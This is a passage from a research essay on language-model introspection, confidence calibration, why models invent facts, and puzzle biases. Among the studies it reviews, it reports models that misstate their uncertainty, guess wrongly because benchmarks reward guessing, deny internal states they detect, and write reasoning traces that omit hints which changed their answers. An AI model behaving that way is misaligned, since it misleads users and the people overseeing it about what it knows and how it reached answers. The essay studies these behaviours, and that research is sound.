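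Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism that detects injections in Gemma 3 27B. By default, "gate" features in later layers push the model to answer no. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each sensitive to certain kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the leading gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied mostly on other parts of the network.

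The detector is more than a single direction that pushes the answer towards "yes". For 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, Gemma reported an injection whether the researchers added the difference between the two concepts or its opposite. A single direction could have pushed the answer towards "yes" for only one of the two injections. Still, a circuit that responds to many kinds of disturbance may be just a more elaborate version of the program with a threshold.

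Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change and doesn't just translate it into words. They asked models to say which of ten positions had received an injection, or that none had. Gemma found the position 66% of the time on average, Qwen 54% and Llama 44%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. When the researchers put the concept's name at a position in the text instead of injecting it, accuracy was low, so the models were not simply pointing to odd words.

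This makes a general alarm a less complete explanation, because it would carry no information about location. But the researchers chose concepts that models had located well in earlier trials, and Llama reported a position in more than a third of the trials that had no injection.

### What each side means by second-order

Kumaran et al. and Singh et al. both use the term "second-order", but they set different requirements for it. Kumaran et al. require only that a separate computation evaluates the answer and can disagree with the process that produced it. Singh et al. also require the resulting representation to be about the model's own states.

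Gemma's error detection meets the first requirement fairly well but doesn't clearly meet the second. A writer can find mistakes in their own essay by reading it as they would read anyone else's, and Gemma may do the same with its answers. It was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers than at rejecting its own ($d'$ was at least 2.57 for supplied answers and 1.67 for its own), probably because it finds its own mistakes plausible. A judgement that an answer doesn't fit a question is about the answer and the question, whoever gave the answer. Kumaran and colleagues' study of confidence ratings leaves open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense.

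Concept injection has the opposite limitation. A model that detects the injection is sensitive to its own activations, but it hasn't evaluated an answer. Of the injection experiments described here, the one with the unintended word comes closest to testing both.

The claim that models lack a reflective system depends more on whether they can check their answers than on whether they are self-aware. A system that rereads its answer, finds that it doesn't fit and replaces it does what a reflective system is supposed to do, even if it represents nothing about itself. Singh and colleagues' critique therefore leaves the evidence for checking mostly intact, and is a stronger objection to claims that models are aware of their own minds.

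Singh and colleagues' controls could still clarify the confidence results. Researchers could train a classifier on only the text of each question and answer, and test whether it predicts which errors Gemma catches as accurately as the line break does. If it did, Gemma's checking might still be useful, but the evidence that it relies on privileged information would be much weaker. Singh and colleagues also say that a signal is a better candidate for self-representation if the model uses it for things like hedging and control. Gemma already uses confidence signals in this way to some extent, since steering them changes how often it abstains.

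### Saying how sure it is

A model can evaluate an answer internally and still misreport the result. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) distinguish factual calibration, where stated confidence matches accuracy, from faithful calibration, where it matches the model's own uncertainty. They estimate that uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time and says it is certain is faithful but factually miscalibrated. A model that gives an answer in only six of ten runs and says it is certain is unfaithful, even if the answer is right.

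Several studies, including one by Yona and colleagues from 2024, found that models systematically misrepresent their uncertainty. Earlier attempts to correct this had drawbacks, since prompts that encourage reflection can lower accuracy and training on fixed sentence templates makes the wording repetitive.

Their own method rewards a model for stating faithful confidence scores and also for knowing how faithful they are. For each reply, let $F$ be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the estimated uncertainty, and $\hat F$ the model's own estimate of that share. The accuracy of the self-assessment is

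$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2.$$

If the model estimates that 90% of its scores are faithful but only 40% are, $Z$ is 0.75. Among replies that are more faithful than average, training gives more weight to those with a higher $Z$. The researchers trained on a single dataset and evaluated the models on ten tasks. They report results up to 63% better than with standard reinforcement learning, with no loss of accuracy and with better self-assessment.

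Training can narrow the gap between the confidence a model states and how consistently it answers. It may connect an existing internal signal to the model's reports, or teach the model which kinds of question it tends to answer inconsistently. Singh and colleagues' input-only classifiers could help distinguish these explanations. In this method, a separate language model turns the scores into phrases that express doubt, so the trained model learns to report numbers rather than to hedge in its own prose.

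Liu, Gani and colleagues describe the effects of ordinary post-training as still unclear. Macar and colleagues found that post-training both creates and suppresses the ability to report injected concepts. Gemma's base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. After training on example replies, checkpoints of another model, OLMo, also failed to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. OLMo began to tell them apart only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

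But post-training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In another experiment, adding a single trained vector to the network raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms.

### A missing monitor or a badly connected one

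Such large gains from small changes suggest that Gemma could already detect many of the injections it denied. Lederman and Mahowald found direct signs of this in their two models. On trials where a model denied an injection, its middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than on trials without one, and later layers then suppressed the difference. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) found a similar signal in a smaller Qwen model. Macar and colleagues report that adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised that model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. For injections, then, the models' main problem is reporting what they detect, much as some confabulating patients seem to have checks that they don't use.

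In Gemma, the signal at the line break distinguished errors the model would later catch from those it would miss, before the prompt asked it to check anything. For most of the missed errors, the internal evaluation seems to have favoured the wrong answer. Linking that evaluation more closely to the model's output would not have helped with these errors, because the model would only have reported the mistaken evaluation more accurately. A closer link might help more with confidence ratings, which omit some of the information in the line-break signal.

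Gemma also checked its answers only because the researchers prompted it to. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to use the same kind of signal, without being prompted, to determine when to abandon a line of thought. Steering the signal partway through a chain of thought would test this. If lowering a reasoning model's internal confidence made it backtrack more often, and raising it made the model continue without correcting its mistakes, the signal would be performing one function of a reflective system.

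## What explanations without human psychology predict

Researchers can also predict a language model's mistakes from how developers built and trained it, without comparing it to a person. This kind of explanation competes with the psychological comparisons when the two predict different mistakes, but mistakes that both predict are not evidence for the psychology.

### Errors expected from next-word prediction

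*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies a way of reasoning from biology to language models. A bird that buries seeds and digs them up months later needs a good memory for places, so a biologist can expect it to have one before running any test. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and depend on them much more than scrub jays do, and they perform better than scrub jays on spatial memory tasks. The corresponding question for language models is what habits a system would acquire from predicting the next word of Internet text.

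Suppose a model receives an input $x$ and has to produce the most probable output $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y),$$

where $P(x \mid y)$ measures how well the output fits the input and $P(y)$ is how common the output is as a piece of text. If a task has only one right answer, every other output should have a fit of zero, so $P(y)$ should make no difference. But a trained network only approximates these probabilities, which leaves wrong answers with some chance. Suppose the right answer has a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.01, but the wrong one is 200 times as common in text. The wrong answer then wins by 2 to 0.9. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models carry out this calculation, only that their behaviour should look as if they did.

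They therefore predicted that models would do better when the right answer is likely text, and better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They also expected likely inputs to help, but less. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The likely sentences came from a news site. The researchers made unlikely ones by replacing some words with improbable words of the same length, then shuffling the word order. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

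| Task | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 51% (likely answer) | 13% (unlikely answer) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% (common version) | 23% (rare version) |
| Encode a sentence in a shift cipher | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |

GPT-4 also decoded messages much better with a shift of 13, which puzzle forums use to hide hints, than with a shift of two. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

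Someone who can decode one message by counting back through the alphabet can presumably decode another, so a comparison with people gives little reason to expect these gaps. Plausibility does influence people, who accepted bad arguments for believable conclusions in the belief-bias experiments. But a person who got stuck halfway through a cipher would be more likely to leave blanks or misspelt words than to write a fluent sentence about the apocalypse.

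The GPT-4 version in these tests dates from June 2023, before reasoning models. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. The model's accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it came back when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

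A task's difficulty can also show in how much reasoning a model uses, even when accuracy barely changes. O1-preview formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words (100% and 99.9%), but it used far more tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task.

McCoy and colleagues attribute o1-preview's improvement to its training in reasoning, and the remaining gaps to next-word prediction. These causes pull in opposite directions, so together they could explain a gap of almost any size. The account would have failed if models had done better on unlikely answers than on likely ones, but no model they tested did.

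Nobody seems to have repeated the cipher tests on the leading models of 2026, which may make too few mistakes on them for a pattern to show. In the closest recent experiment, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026, *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*) gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. All 26 shifts were equally plausible, but each model preferred some over others, in its own pattern. This is evidence that recent small models have a built-in bias like $P(y)$. Because the questions had no right answer, the experiment doesn't measure how often the bias causes mistakes.

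### The statistics of invented facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain invented facts without assuming that something monitors a model's answers or has failed to monitor them. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

Their argument begins with a base model trained on text that contains no errors at all. To write only valid statements, such a model would in effect have to be able to tell valid statements from errors. Imagine using it to sort a mixture that is half valid statements and half errors, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

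$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is how often the model writes errors, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is how often the sorting goes wrong, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. If someone's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can sort claims about it no better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is about one half. The second term is small too, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Nearly everything the model writes about that birthday will therefore be wrong. Spelling follows patterns a model can learn, so the same argument predicts few spelling mistakes.

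The researchers also derive a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. A base model that imitates its training text will state birthdays it has never seen about as often as new text of the same kind would, and it has to make up those dates.

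None of this makes invented facts inevitable. A program that gave stored answers to a list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would invent nothing, though it would imitate human text poorly. Post-training can move a model toward saying "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, so Kalai and colleagues need a second argument to explain why chatbots still make things up.

### What a guess is worth

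The second argument is about how developers score models. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$. The table works this out for a guess that is 20% likely to be right.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of the guess | Confidence above which guessing pays |
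|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

If a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. O4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, but if a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

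Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams, much as Astral Codex Ten does. But their derivation depends only on the scoring rule, and it applies to any system that developers select by its score.

This account makes several predictions that the comparison with confabulating patients does not. It predicts how often a base model will invent facts, based on a count of the model's training data. It also predicts that the model will make mistakes about details that rarely occur in text, rather than common facts such as the capitals of countries. By contrast, Henry, the patient with frontal damage, was wrong about the length of his 30-year marriage, which he must have been reminded of constantly. Finally, the account predicts that developers could reduce invention by changing what they reward.

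A scoring rule that doesn't penalize wrong answers explains some individual errors less well. Claude invented a paper by Andrej Karpathy because the familiar name suppressed its tendency to decline. The scoring rule rewards a guess about an unknown name just as much, so it doesn't explain why the name's familiarity mattered. The comparison with people who feel that they know an answer because the question sounds familiar fits this case better.

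### Do models respond to the stakes?

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the penalty so a model can adjust to it. The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a case study of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition, a model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy rankings would have a reason not to use it.

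*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four models abstained more as the stakes rose when the prompt stated the scoring rule. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that never answered. In a similar test on 12 versions of small open models, abstention depended much more on the prompt's wording than on the stakes. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

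That is a problem for the proposed remedy more than for the explanation, which is about what training rewards, not what a prompt says. Moon's training experiments are more relevant. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained on two thresholds did not follow new thresholds consistently. One trained on four answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a stricter test of rule-following. Moon also cites earlier work in which a single model adjusted only weakly when told the penalty, while models each trained for one penalty did well when penalties were high. Penalties during training therefore seem to change how often a model guesses, but it is harder to train a model that adjusts to the stakes it is given.

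Researchers could directly test whether benchmarks cause chatbots to make things up by developing two chatbots in the same way, except that they select one by accuracy and the other by a score that penalizes wrong answers. Without such a test, the case against the benchmarks rests on reasoning about incentives and on comparisons like the one between OpenAI's two models, which also differ in many other ways.

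### Human fallacies or familiar wording?

When a language model makes the same mistake as people on a puzzle, it may share their bias, or it may be reacting to particular words. The best-known such puzzle describes Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People tend to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The usual explanation is that people choose the longer option because it fits the description better.

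Jiang, Xie and colleagues changed puzzle details that should not matter (*A Peek into Token Bias*, 2024). In one example, GPT-4 solved a new problem of this type after seeing the Linda puzzle with its solution, but failed when Linda was renamed "Bob" in the solved puzzle. In another test, both GPT-4 and Claude did worse on a well-known puzzle about racing 25 horses when the horses were replaced with bunnies or other animals.

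They compared the two versions of each problem in pairs. If $n_{12}$ is the number of pairs in which a model solves only the original, and $n_{21}$ the number in which it solves only the altered version, then

$$z = \frac{n_{21} - n_{12}}{\sqrt{n_{21} + n_{12}}}.$$

With 30 pairs of the first kind and 10 of the second, $z$ is about −3.2, which would rarely happen by chance. If a model reasons the same way about both versions, it should slip equally often in each, and $z$ should be near zero.

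Jiang and colleagues conclude that most models succeed on classic problems by recognising superficial patterns. But some of their changes to the problems can't distinguish this from a human bias. One problem describes Kai, a community leader who is passionate about his cultural heritage. In the original, the longer option says he joins cultural preservation groups, and in the altered version it says he plays the ukulele. If models make fewer mistakes after this change, they may be responding more to how well an option fits the description than to particular tokens. People's errors are usually explained the same way. Changing the name Linda to Bob is more informative, because someone misled by a stereotype wouldn't be expected to reason better when the character is called Linda.

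These models are old, but *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports similar results for eight recent ones, each tested with and without written reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on textbook probability exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. The models solved famous paradoxes almost perfectly, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the paradoxes. The largest drops were mostly among models that answered without written reasoning. The drop is only a rough measure of memorisation, because some of the stronger models recognised the originals anyway and a disguise can make a problem harder to follow.

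One disguised problem is especially useful for telling the explanations apart. In the original Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another to show a goat, and the contestant may switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car, from 1/3 to 2/3, though most people think it makes no difference. In the new version, sheep replace the goats, and the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host can't tell the two sheep apart and happens to reveal the ordinary one.

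If the contestant first picked the special sheep, which has a probability of 1/3, the host had to reveal the ordinary sheep. If the contestant picked the car, also 1/3, the host revealed the ordinary sheep half the time. If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it. The probability that the first door hides the special sheep is therefore

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/6} = \frac{2}{3},$$

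so the contestant should stay. Several models said "switch". This is neither the right answer nor the usual human mistake, but it is the famous answer to the original problem. A person who had memorised that answer might make the same error, so it doesn't show that models are unlike people in general. It does show that a fallacy familiar from psychology was not the cause.

Avena and colleagues' results suggest that a model which can reason sometimes retrieves a familiar answer instead. Their own conclusion, that language models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners, goes too far. The best model they tested got 84% of the counterintuitive problems right, and memorised answers could not have produced the long proofs of open problems that AI systems completed in 2026.

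### Effects on research

Critics of human comparisons also worry about what researchers overlook. McCoy and colleagues point out that tests designed for people tend to reveal the abilities that models share with us and miss weaknesses specific to models. Their cipher tests are good evidence for this, because someone writing an exam for humans would have no reason to test the same cipher with both likely and unlikely answers.

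Ibrahim and Cheng identify five assumptions that researchers carry over from people when they build and study models, including that human-like methods are the best ones for a model to use. One of their examples is splitting text into parts of words, which they say follows human intuition. Models that process raw bytes instead have shown promise at avoiding problems such as sensitivity to misspelling. Word pieces are a questionable example, though, because they often don't look natural to people. Kalai and colleagues report that "DEEPSEEK" can become D, EEP, SEE and K. Promising alternatives also don't show how much research the assumption prevented. Ibrahim and Cheng's count of human-like wording in abstracts measures how common the language is, not how it affects research.

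Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) are harsher in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They argue that calling the tokens before an answer "thinking" is dangerous, because it confuses people about what models are and how to use them, and that it leads to questionable research. There is good evidence that readers who take these tokens as a record of a model's thinking will sometimes be wrong, since reasoning models often don't mention hints that changed their answers.

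Changes of direction in the middle of a chain of thought can also be misread as moments of human insight or doubt. If doubt causes them, they should be more common when a model is less certain. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this in small Qwen and Llama models working on mathematics problems. The changes were not more common when the models were less certain, and any detectable relationship was that they were less common. This weakens the suggestion that internal doubt makes reasoning models abandon a line of thought, at least for small models.

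It is much harder to establish whether the word "thinking" itself has damaged research, because researchers could misread chains of thought under any name, and the people who exposed the omissions used the same vocabulary. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, sort the possible risks of human-like descriptions into 21 concerns, but their list doesn't measure how often these risks occur.

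An analogy with human thinking can lead to a useful method even if it is wrong about why the method works. Ibrahim and Cheng credit such analogies with helping to produce chain-of-thought prompting, and they want researchers to use approaches both with and without them. But they doubt that the method works for the reasons it would help a person. They cite a suggestion that the prompt steers a model towards the parts of its training data where people explain solutions, and a finding that examples made of random tokens can help as much as worked reasoning. This evidence can't fully explain the method's success, because tracking rearranged cups requires the written steps to record where each cup is.

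Explanations that avoid human psychology can still rest on bad assumptions. Lin warns that people who describe a model as "just autocomplete" mistake the goal of its pretraining for a full account of the finished system, and so dismiss abilities it has. McCoy and colleagues avoid this mistake by predicting which tasks will be harder rather than which are impossible.

### When the accounts agree

Explanations with and without human psychology often predict the same behaviour because people wrote the training text. If many people answer a puzzle wrongly and write their answers down, a model that predicts text will learn the wrong answer. It can reproduce the error without having a small working memory or disliking effort, which are among the reasons psychologists give for the human error. Similarly, Claude can learn the schoolbook explanation of addition from text and give it without having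 added the two numbers that way.

Researchers can test explanations based on common text against those based on human psychology in cases where the two predict different results. Famous puzzles appear online with their solutions, so a model that learned from this text should do better on the original wording than on a disguised version, as Avena and colleagues found. A model that made mistakes because the reasoning was too demanding should do about equally badly on both. People who have studied the puzzles may also do better on the original wording, so a fair comparison needs human participants who have seen the answers too.

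But a model can learn more from human text than answers to copy. Much of what people write contains the results of planning, calculating and correcting mistakes, and a model may predict it better if it does some of that work itself. Claude, for example, chooses a rhyme before writing the line. Training can explain why a model would acquire such a process, but researchers still have to look inside the model to find out whether it has one and how it works.
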